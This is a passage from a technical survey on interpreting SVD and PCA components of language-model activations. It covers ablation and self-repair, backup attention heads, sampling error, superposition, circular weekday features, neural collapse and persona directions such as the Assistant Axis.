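Suppose a component contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it makes the normalisation step scale up what remains by 2%. The logit then falls by only 0.21, because the rescaling adds back 0.29. This matters more for a leading SVD component. If the component accounts for 36% of an activation's squared length, removing it leaves 80% of the length, and the next normalisation step scales up the rest by 25%.

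Rushing and Nanda doubt that the rest of the mechanism has a single explanation, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes one: some directions in later layers always oppose the signal, and removing the signal also removes the opposition. If a neuron adds 3 to a logit and a later one subtracts 1 in response, removing the first neuron also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3.

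In that account, a later direction's contribution is linear in the dose, $E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$, and the slope $\gamma$ is negative if the direction opposes the signal. The researchers tested 81 directions in four models that judged statements true or false. They found reliable slopes for 68 directions, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at doses in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91. For these directions, this is good evidence against a response that switches on only after removal. But the directions come from one task, and the researchers selected them because their output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth or falsehood.

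Under either account, the drop understates what the component contributes in the intact model. An analyst who wants to know what would happen without the component should report the total effect. Explaining how the model normally reaches its prediction also requires the direct effect, measured with later layers held at their original outputs. The total Sobol index doesn't solve this problem, because computing it also involves running the later layers, and whatever they restore lowers the index. With a linear output head and no normalisation after the cut, the direct and total effects are equal.

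### Hidden backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies parts of a model that take over when others fail. In the name-completion task, three attention heads in GPT-2 Small help copy the right name to the output. Removing all three changes the logit gap between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight documented backups compensate. Removing the three together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

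Their method measures each candidate's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set $S$, and ranks candidates by the increase:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \text{effect}(u \mid \text{intact}).$$

The head described earlier outputs the larger of two contributions, each equal to 1. Removing component 2 alone has no effect, but removing it after component 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so component 2's growth is 1.

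Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part under any score based only on its own activation, gradient and individual removal in the intact model. In GPT-2 Small, ranking by growth placed a backup above a non-backup 94% of the time, compared with 58% to 67% for scores from the intact model. Those scores still beat the 50% expected from guessing, so the backups probably aren't completely dormant. As a control, the researchers removed other sets of three attention heads, choosing from 5,000 random sets the 16 that best matched the original three in depth, damage and size of the change in output. Ranking by growth then put the backup higher only about 40% of the time, no better than guessing, so the growth depends on which heads were removed and not just on how much damage the removal did.

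For 20 SVD components, rescoring the rest after removing the top one takes 19 more runs of the head per text, whereas testing every pair takes 190. But the analyst must first choose which components to remove. In the example with two equal contributions, neither component scores above zero when removed alone, so an ordinary removal ranking gives no reason to start with either. The total Sobol index is the better first step because it gives each component a score of 0.6.

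### Size is a poor guide to effect

Ranking components by singular value can go badly wrong, though it would be more convenient than removing them. Two studies show this for decompositions of weights, not activations. The same problem applies to activations, because the singular value leaves out something that a component's effect on the output depends on.

In Xu's experiments, described earlier, the directions that the unembedding amplifies least had outsized effects on predictions. Two measures of a change in the logits show why. If the logit of token $t$ changes by $\delta_t$, the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, then

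$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t<t'}(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2, \qquad F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t<t'}p_t\,p_{t'}\,(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2.$$

$D$ measures how far the logits move and weights every pair of tokens equally, while $F$ approximates the change in the prediction and gives most weight to pairs of likely tokens. Suppose the model is split evenly between "cup" and "glass", and an edit raises one logit by $\epsilon$ and lowers the other by $\epsilon$. Then $D = 2\epsilon^2$ and $F = 0.5\epsilon^2$. If the two tokens each had a probability of 0.001 instead, the same edit would give the same $D$, but $F$ would be about 500 times smaller. The singular values determine $D$ but don't depend on the token probabilities.

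The most likely token changed in 25% to 48% of documents when the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values were replaced by their averages, compared with 10% to 29% for random changes of the same length. Small directions are therefore not safe to ignore, although removing the top 5% raised the loss by at least as much as removing the bottom 5% in nine of the ten models.

The opposite case appears in *Beyond Components*, where Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) applied SVD to the weight matrices inside GPT-2 Small. They gave each direction a mask between 0 and 1 and trained the masks to preserve the model's predictions while using as few directions as possible. One task was to complete sentences like "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she".

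One direction in the last layer has a singular value of 22.07, the largest of the eight listed, and it promotes words like "her" and "herself". Its mask was 0.000013. Its average activity is almost the same whether the right answer is "he" (0.755) or "she" (0.774), so it can't help the model choose between them. Another direction has a singular value of only 9.15, but its average activity is −0.273 for "he" and 0.652 for "she", and its mask was 1. Multiplying each singular value by the gap between the two averages gives 0.4 for the first direction and 8.5 for the second.

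This evidence comes from a learned mask, not a removal test. When the mask is near zero, the method replaces the direction's value with its value from a similar sentence that has a different answer. For the large direction, the two values are nearly the same, so the model keeps whatever constant the direction normally supplies. Setting the direction to zero might still do damage, as zeroing the massive activations did in LLaMA2-7B.

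### Sampling error

An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent texts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 86% accuracy, the standard error is 1.1 points for 1,000 texts and 0.12 points for 88,000. If the accuracies before and after removal came from separate sets of texts, the standard error of their difference would be $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. With 1,000 texts in each set, a difference would have to be about 3 points to be distinguishable from chance.

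Removal experiments can estimate the drop in accuracy more precisely by using the same texts before and after the removal. Most predictions don't change, and only those that do affect the result. If $b$ of the $n$ texts go from right to wrong and $c$ go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/n$ when the fall is small. McNemar's test checks whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than would be expected by chance.

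In *TaCo*, removing component 1 lowered occupation accuracy by 0.1 points, or about 88 of 88,000 biographies. This drop is smaller than the standard error of either accuracy, but it could still be a real effect. If 144 predictions became wrong and 56 became right, the standard error of the net loss would be 14 biographies, and the loss of 88 would be six times that. If 5,044 became wrong and 4,956 became right, the net loss would be the same but its standard error would be 100, so the loss could easily be chance. Both cases give the same two accuracies, so it helps to also report how many predictions changed in each direction.

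When the head is retrained, part of the difference in performance comes from randomness in training. Using more test texts doesn't reduce that randomness, so the analyst also has to repeat the training several times.

The formulas assume independent texts. Punglia and colleagues had 2,750 answers to 250 problems, each in eleven languages, but translations of the same problem tend to be easy or hard together. They therefore used a paired bootstrap. They drew 250 problems at random with replacement, kept all the translations and edits of each problem together, recomputed the differences, and repeated this 4,000 times. Tokens from the same document aren't independent either, so the same precaution applies to an activation matrix with one row per token.

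### Ranking and testing on separate texts

Suppose an analyst removes 20 components that have no real effect, and each measured drop has a standard error of 1 point. If the errors are independent, the largest drop will average 1.9 points, and there is a 64% chance that at least one component passes a test with a 5% false-positive rate. An analyst who picks the top component and reports its drop on the same texts will therefore overstate its importance, even if every measurement is unbiased.

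The remedy is to rank the components on one set of texts and measure the effect of removing the top ones on another. The averages or optimal replacement values should also come from the first set. Xu used 512 documents to compute averages and rank directions, and another 1,024 to measure the effects. Repeating the ranking on random subsets of the first set shows which components keep a stable rank.

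If there is too little data to split, a correction for multiple comparisons helps. Punglia and colleagues tested 37 edits on the same 250 problems and used the Holm correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/37, about 0.0014. Three edits raised the share of answers that were correct and in the right language, but only one of the 37 comparisons on this measure remained significant after correction. The best edit gained 1.6 points. The correction limits false positives but doesn't remove the upward bias in the best edit's measured gain. The researchers acknowledge that this gain needs to be confirmed on new problems.

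## Why a component need not be a concept

If a component passes all of these checks, and removing it lowers performance on new texts by more than removing comparable directions does, then the model's performance depends on it. But the component could still be part of a concept, a blend of several, or a pattern that SVD extracts from almost any smooth data.

### Overlapping ideas

SVD's directions are always perpendicular, but a model has no reason to store related ideas that way. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, explain why overlap can be useful. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appear in each passage of Wikipedia text, and trained small networks to compress these records and rebuild them. The network gives each word $i$ a direction $w_i$. Apart from a constant and a final non-linear step, it rebuilds the word's value as

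$$\hat f_i = \lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\, f_j,$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. The sum is interference from other words, which researchers usually treat as noise.

If "Christmas" and "December" always appeared together, the network could store both along one line, each with length $1/\sqrt2$. The rebuilt value for "Christmas" would then be half its own value plus half that of "December", which is correct and uses one dimension instead of two. When "December" appears alone, "Christmas" wrongly gets 0.5, but the non-linear step can suppress such errors. In the trained networks, words with related meanings clustered when compression was strong. The clusters weakened with more dimensions and returned when training penalised large weights, as language-model training usually does.

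SVD can't return overlapping directions, and even a slight overlap can change its components a lot. If two independent ideas have equal variance $s^2$ and their directions are at an angle $\theta$, the components are the sum and the difference of the two directions, with variances

$$s^2(1+\cos\theta) \quad\text{and}\quad s^2(1-\cos\theta).$$

This holds when the two ideas are 60 degrees apart, as in the earlier example of surgery and teaching, and also at 89 degrees, where each component is about 45 degrees from both ideas. When the variances are unequal, the first component lies closer to the stronger idea. At 60 degrees with variances of 4 and 1, it is within 7 degrees of that idea, but the second component is 37 degrees from the weaker one.

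*Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* defends perpendicular directions by pointing out that concept vectors trained from examples can be closely aligned even when the concepts are unrelated. Moving an activation along one vector then also moves it along the other, so the analyst can't tell which concept caused the effect. This is a good reason to use perpendicular directions in experiments, but it isn't evidence that the model's own concepts are perpendicular.

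### Ideas that barely vary

Centring removes whatever all the texts share, so if every text in the table is formal, no component will represent formality.

The order of the components also depends on the choice of texts. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, ran PCA on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B for sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times and seven days. The first component mostly represented the time, and the next two together represented the day. If every sentence had used the same time, the time component would have had almost no variance, and the day would have come first.

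A decomposition without a formality component is incomplete, but its other components are no less meaningful. However, a component's rank depends on the collection of texts as much as on the model, so it is unsafe to call the first component the model's "main concept".

### Ties and near ties

As noted for the biographies, SVD doesn't determine the directions of components with equal singular values. Suppose the first two components represent "happy" and "formal", and both have the singular value $\sigma$. Their part of the table is $\sigma U_2V_2^{\mathsf T}$, where $U_2$ and $V_2$ hold the first two columns of $U$ and $V$. For any rotation $R$ of the plane,

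$$\sigma\, U_2 V_2^{\mathsf T} = \sigma\,(U_2R)(V_2R)^{\mathsf T},$$

because $RR^{\mathsf T}$ is the identity. The rotated directions are therefore an equally valid SVD. A rotation of 45 degrees gives these scores:

| Text | Happy | Formal | (Formal + happy)/√2 | (Formal − happy)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding speech | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Birthday message | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.4 |
| Letter of complaint | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
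| Angry chat message | −1 | −1 | −1.4 | 0 |

Both pairs of components rebuild every text exactly. The mixtures may even be easier to label, because each end of a mixture has only one kind of text. Someone who saw complaints at one end and birthday messages at the other might confidently call the component "customer service versus greetings".

Removal tests don't reveal whether a component matches a single concept. For example, one head might predict whether a text is happy using only its happiness score, and another might predict whether it is formal using only its formality score. When the score a head uses is zero, its prediction is no better than chance.

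| Component removed | Fall in accuracy on "happy" | Fall in accuracy on "formal" |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 50 points | 0 |
| Formal | 0 | 50 points |
| Either mixture | 25 points | 25 points |

Both mixtures matter to both tasks, so an analyst who looked only for a drop in performance would count each of them as important.

Exact ties are rare in real data, but near ties cause nearly the same trouble. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far a direction can turn when the data change slightly. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a convenient form. Let $C$ be the true covariance matrix of the activations, $\hat C$ the one estimated from a sample, and $\lambda_j$ the true variance along component $j$. The angle between the true direction $v_j$ and the estimated direction $\hat v_j$ satisfies

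$$\sin\angle(\hat v_j, v_j) \;\le\; \frac{2\,\lVert \hat C - C\rVert}{\min(\lambda_{j-1}-\lambda_j,\; \lambda_j-\lambda_{j+1})}.$$

The norm in the numerator is the largest error in the variance along any direction, and the denominator is the gap between the component's variance and the nearest other variance. For the first component, this is the gap to the second component's variance. Yu and colleagues also prove a version for singular vectors, which uses gaps between squared singular values.

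Suppose the true variances are 1.05 for "happy" and 0.95 for "formal", and the two are unrelated. In a sample of 400 texts, a chance covariance of about 0.05 between them is ordinary. If that is the only error, the first component turns by 22.5 degrees, almost halfway to an even mixture. The bound is $2\times0.05/0.1 = 1$, which rules out no angle. With variances of 1.5 and 0.5, the same error turns the component by only 3 degrees, and the bound limits the turn to at most 6.

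The plane that two nearly tied components span can be stable even when the components aren't. For a group of $d$ components, the gaps inside the group drop out of the bound, which becomes

$$\lVert \sin\Theta\rVert_F \;\le\; \frac{2\sqrt d\;\lVert \hat C - C\rVert}{\text{gap between the group and the other components}},$$

where $\Theta$ holds the angles between the true and estimated subspaces. If the third variance is 0.15, the happy–formal plane can turn by at most about 10 degrees. It may then be accurate to say that the plane represents mood and formality, even though neither component alone represents one of them.

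Well-separated components don't have this problem, and other methods can choose directions within a tied group, but choosing directions always takes an extra assumption. Liu and colleagues note in *Concept Component Analysis* that many different sets of concepts could produce the same activations. They therefore assume that only a few concepts are active in each text, but warn that several such solutions may still fit equally well and that some may capture noise.

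A large gap between singular values shows that the data determine a component's direction, but not that the component represents a single concept. The surgery and teaching components were both well separated, yet each was a mixture.

### More concepts than components

A layer may store more concepts than it has coordinates, which forces their directions to overlap. This is the superposition described at the start, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates in small artificial networks. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, find strong superposition in four families of open language models, and they cite a lower limit on the overlap. If $\nu$ directions of length 1 share $m$ dimensions, with $\nu \ge m$, then

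$$\max_{i\ne j} |w_i\cdot w_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{\nu-m}{m(\nu-1)}}.$$

Any 50,000 directions in 768 dimensions must include a pair with an overlap of at least 0.04, which is small enough that a full layer could in principle keep them all nearly perpendicular. Truncating to 20 components raises that minimum to 0.22. Even 100 directions in 20 dimensions must include a pair with an overlap of at least 0.20. If there are more independent concepts than components, some components must combine several concepts.

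*Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of five features in three dimensions: rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails. One possible arrangement puts rock, paper and scissors at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, with heads and tails at opposite ends of a third axis. If each text activates one feature and all five are equally common, the first component separates heads from tails and is easy to read. The other two components have equal singular values, so SVD might return "rock versus the other two" and "paper versus scissors", or any rotation of that pair.

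In practice, too, a highly ranked component can mix unrelated concepts. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* reports that the top-ranked component for the image class "police van" responded to both vehicle parts and dogs' paws. To split such a component, the method collects the images that score highest on it, groups them by the similarity of their activations, discards very small groups and uses the average activation of each remaining group as a new direction. This gave one direction for the police logo and another for dog fur. An analyst can do the same with the highest-scoring texts for a language-model component, provided the different concepts appear in different texts.

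Superposition is less of an obstacle when the texts cover a narrow range. A model may store thousands of concepts, but only those that vary within the table have to share the components, and a set of short biographies varies in far fewer ways than text from the whole web. It is also unclear how much of the detail found in toy networks applies to real models. *Toy Models of Superposition* predicts that superposition itself will appear in real models, but it treats its geometric results as much more uncertain.

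### Weekdays in a plane

Some ideas may not fit on a single direction at all. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature with several dimensions as reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it in one of two ways:

- The parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be for place names.
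- The parts are never active together, as with breeds of dog, where each text mentions only one.

If no rotation and shift does either, the feature is irreducible. Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers measure how close a feature comes.

They found that the days of the week form a circle in calendar order in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. If the days are evenly spaced, one valid SVD gives component 1 these scores:

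| Day | Score |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1 |
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.90 |

Suppose a model represents the days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle, and component 1 is highest for Monday. Tuesday and Sunday then have the same value on component 1, so its only natural label is something like "close to Monday". Component 2 separates those two days, so the two components together represent the day of the week. Because the circle is symmetrical, the components also have equal singular values, and another valid SVD could put Thursday at the top of component 1.

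The circle affects the models' answers. Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced the part of the activation outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations with those from a prompt about the other day. Changing the activation this way usually worked better than swapping only the top five principal components.

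GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and guessing would get about 7. A shape in the activations is therefore not evidence that the model can use it for a task.

Engels and colleagues also reported that phrases like "very early on Monday" move the activation towards Sunday, which suggested a continuous circle. Gupta and colleagues found that the shifts are real but small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts. When the researchers moved the activation along the circle, the hour the model predicted hardly changed. Small changes to the activation had the least effect near the seven days and the most in between. The evidence now favours seven separate states arranged in a ring,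 but the ring still takes two dimensions, so a single component can't capture it.

It isn't known how common such features are. Engels and colleagues say it is unclear why they didn't find more interpretable ones. SVD can still find the right plane, so it helps to plot neighbouring components against each other before naming them separately, especially if their singular values are close.

### Waves from smooth data

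PCA can also produce tidy patterns that don't correspond to separate concepts. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) describes a demonstration by Shinn in which smooth signals that differ by shifts in time or space yield wave-shaped components, even if the signals themselves don't oscillate. The paper also shows three very different sets of points with identical principal components: a single bell-curve cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and an outline of a dinosaur.

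A random walk, in which each step is pure chance, gives an even starker example. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) shows that the position at step $t$ of an $n$-step walk has a score on component $k$ proportional to

$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right).$$

The first component separates the start of the random walk from its end, and the second separates the middle from both ends. The variances fall roughly as $1/k^2$, so the first component of a long walk holds about 61% of the total. An activation matrix with a row for each token of one long document could behave similarly if the activations drift over the document. An analyst might label component 2 "main argument versus introduction and conclusion", even though random drift would produce the same pattern.

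Similar waves appear in language models for a less accidental reason. How often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that if this held exactly, simple word-embedding models would place the months so that their scores on the principal components are sines and cosines of the time of year, in tied pairs. The predictions also match the activations of large language models. The pattern survived in word embeddings even after the researchers deleted every sentence that mentions two months together, because many other words also vary with the season.

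The first pair of waves gives the calendar circle, which reflects the order of the months. The next pair completes two cycles a year, so one of its components could be high in January and July and low in April and October. The theory predicts this wave from the smooth statistics alone, so the component need not represent a concept like "extreme versus mild weather", even though that label fits its values.

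A component that arises from simple statistics can still be useful, as models use the weekday circle to answer questions. But because simple statistics can produce regular shapes, a regular shape is weak evidence for a concept. Analysts can compare their components with those from artificial data that are equally smooth but have no meaning, such as a random walk with the same number of steps.

### Where components do match real distinctions

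SVD components are most likely to match concepts in classifiers, because training can organise a classifier's last layer around the labels. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that, as training continues, the last-layer activations for each class gather around their average. The class averages also approach equal distances from the overall average and equal angles to one another. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, adds that the classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest average.

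After centring, the averages of $C$ classes span at most $C-1$ dimensions. If the activations in each class collapsed completely to their average, $C-1$ components would therefore hold all the variance. For the 28 occupations in *TaCo*, that would be 27 components. Partial collapse would help explain why 20 components kept most of the information a classifier needed to predict occupations.

With two classes, the single remaining component is exactly the distinction between them. With three equally common classes whose averages form an equilateral triangle, the two components have equal variance, as with rock, paper and scissors. Unequal class sizes can break the tie. Suppose 60% of the texts are about professors, 20% about surgeons and 20% about dentists, and each corner of the triangle is at distance 1 from its centre. The first component then separates professors from the other two, with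 variance 0.54, and the second separates surgeons from dentists, with variance 0.30. Both are real distinctions, but their order reflects how common the occupations are.

Ordinary language models don't meet the conditions for this kind of collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists several, including training past zero error and giving near-identical inputs the same label. Next-word prediction doesn't meet the second, because many different words can follow the same phrase. Even in a classifier, the components mostly recover the labels people supplied for training. They show which classes the last layer separates, but not which concepts earlier layers used to separate them.

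Leading components can still be interpretable in large general-purpose models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three open chat models with 27 to 70 billion parameters to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. Each character answered the same 240 questions under five instructions. The researchers averaged the activations over each character's answers, subtracted the overall average and ran PCA on the resulting vectors.

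The first component ran from fantastical characters to roles like evaluator and consultant. Its ordering of the characters correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The models' default assistant persona fell almost at one end of this component, but in the middle part of the range on the next nine. The researchers then defined an "Assistant Axis" directly, by subtracting the average character from the default assistant. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. Shifting activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities, and both directions worked about equally well for such interventions.

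This is good evidence that a component can match a recognisable idea and affect behaviour. But the design of the table contributed a lot to this result. Averaging over the same questions for every character removed most of the variation in subject matter, so nearly all the variation left for PCA to capture was between characters. On ordinary conversations, the persona components accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance.

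The later components were also harder to interpret. The second seemed to run from collective to individual characters in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic ones in Gemma. Lu and colleagues put question marks after their labels for the third, and Gemma's third component had almost nothing in common with those of the other two models. Lu and colleagues recommend computing the axis directly in other models, because the first component won't always match it.

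The direction can also vary within one model. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computes the axis for Qwen3-32B in 30 other languages. Its cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Sampling noise doesn't seem to explain the low Swahili figure, because two separate runs agreed at 0.89. Most of the axes still appeared to encode the assistant, so one concept may have different directions in different languages.

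### Tests for calling a component a concept

To count as a concept, a component must have a label that predicts its scores on new texts, but a smooth wave or an accidental mixture can have such a label too. Four further tests address the objections more directly.

An analyst can test whether components are stable across samples by splitting the texts at random, decomposing each half, and matching the directions by the absolute value of their dot product. A component without a close match shouldn't get its own name. If two or three components change but the space they span stays the same, the analyst can study that space as a unit. The test is also worth repeating on another kind of text, because stability across samples doesn't guarantee stability across kinds of text. The Swahili axis, for example, was stable across samples but differed greatly from the English one.

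Removing or shifting the component should change the behavior its label implies and leave other abilities mostly intact. In the example of tied components, removing "happy" lowers the score on one task by 50 points and leaves the other unchanged, while removing a mixture lowers both scores by 25 points. The analyst should choose the comparison tasks before seeing the results and include some closely related to the label. For a supposed gender component, predicting age or nationality is a harder test than predicting whether a text is in French.

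To test whether SVD's choice of axes matters, an analyst can replace the kept directions $V_r$ with $V_rQ$, where $Q$ is a random $r\times r$ rotation. The new directions span the same space and rebuild the activations equally well, so any advantage of the originals must come from where SVD places its axes. The analyst labels and tests both sets in the same way, using labellers who don't know which set they are seeing. If SVD's axes were no better than random ones, its components would have a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of 99 random rotations.

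A comparison between SVD components and rotated ones should use label accuracy and selectivity, not the size of the drop after removal. The first SVD component holds at least as much variance as any rotated one, so removing it is usually a bigger edit.

With only two dimensions, we can try a range of angles instead of using random draws. Engels and colleagues do this in their test for irreducible features, estimating at each angle how much information each axis gives about the other. In the happy–formal table, the original axes share no information and the 45-degree mixtures share one bit, so the texts give a reason to prefer the original axes, as in the earlier ICA example.

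One baseline is to run the same texts through an untrained copy of the model, with random weights, then decompose its activations and label the components. Such a model still passes on some information about which words a text contains and how long it is, so themes like "texts full of numbers" may appear without any learning. If the trained model's components are no easier to label than these, their readability probably comes from the texts and is little evidence of what the model learned.

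Delisle and Tan used untrained copies in the same way when they measured variance at each layer. For removal scores, the analyst also has to train a new head on the untrained model's activations, because the original head doesn't work on them. The trained model may still use a component that fails this test, since a model can use information that was already easy to extract from its input. If removing the component had a selective effect on the trained model's own output, that would be evidence that the model uses it.
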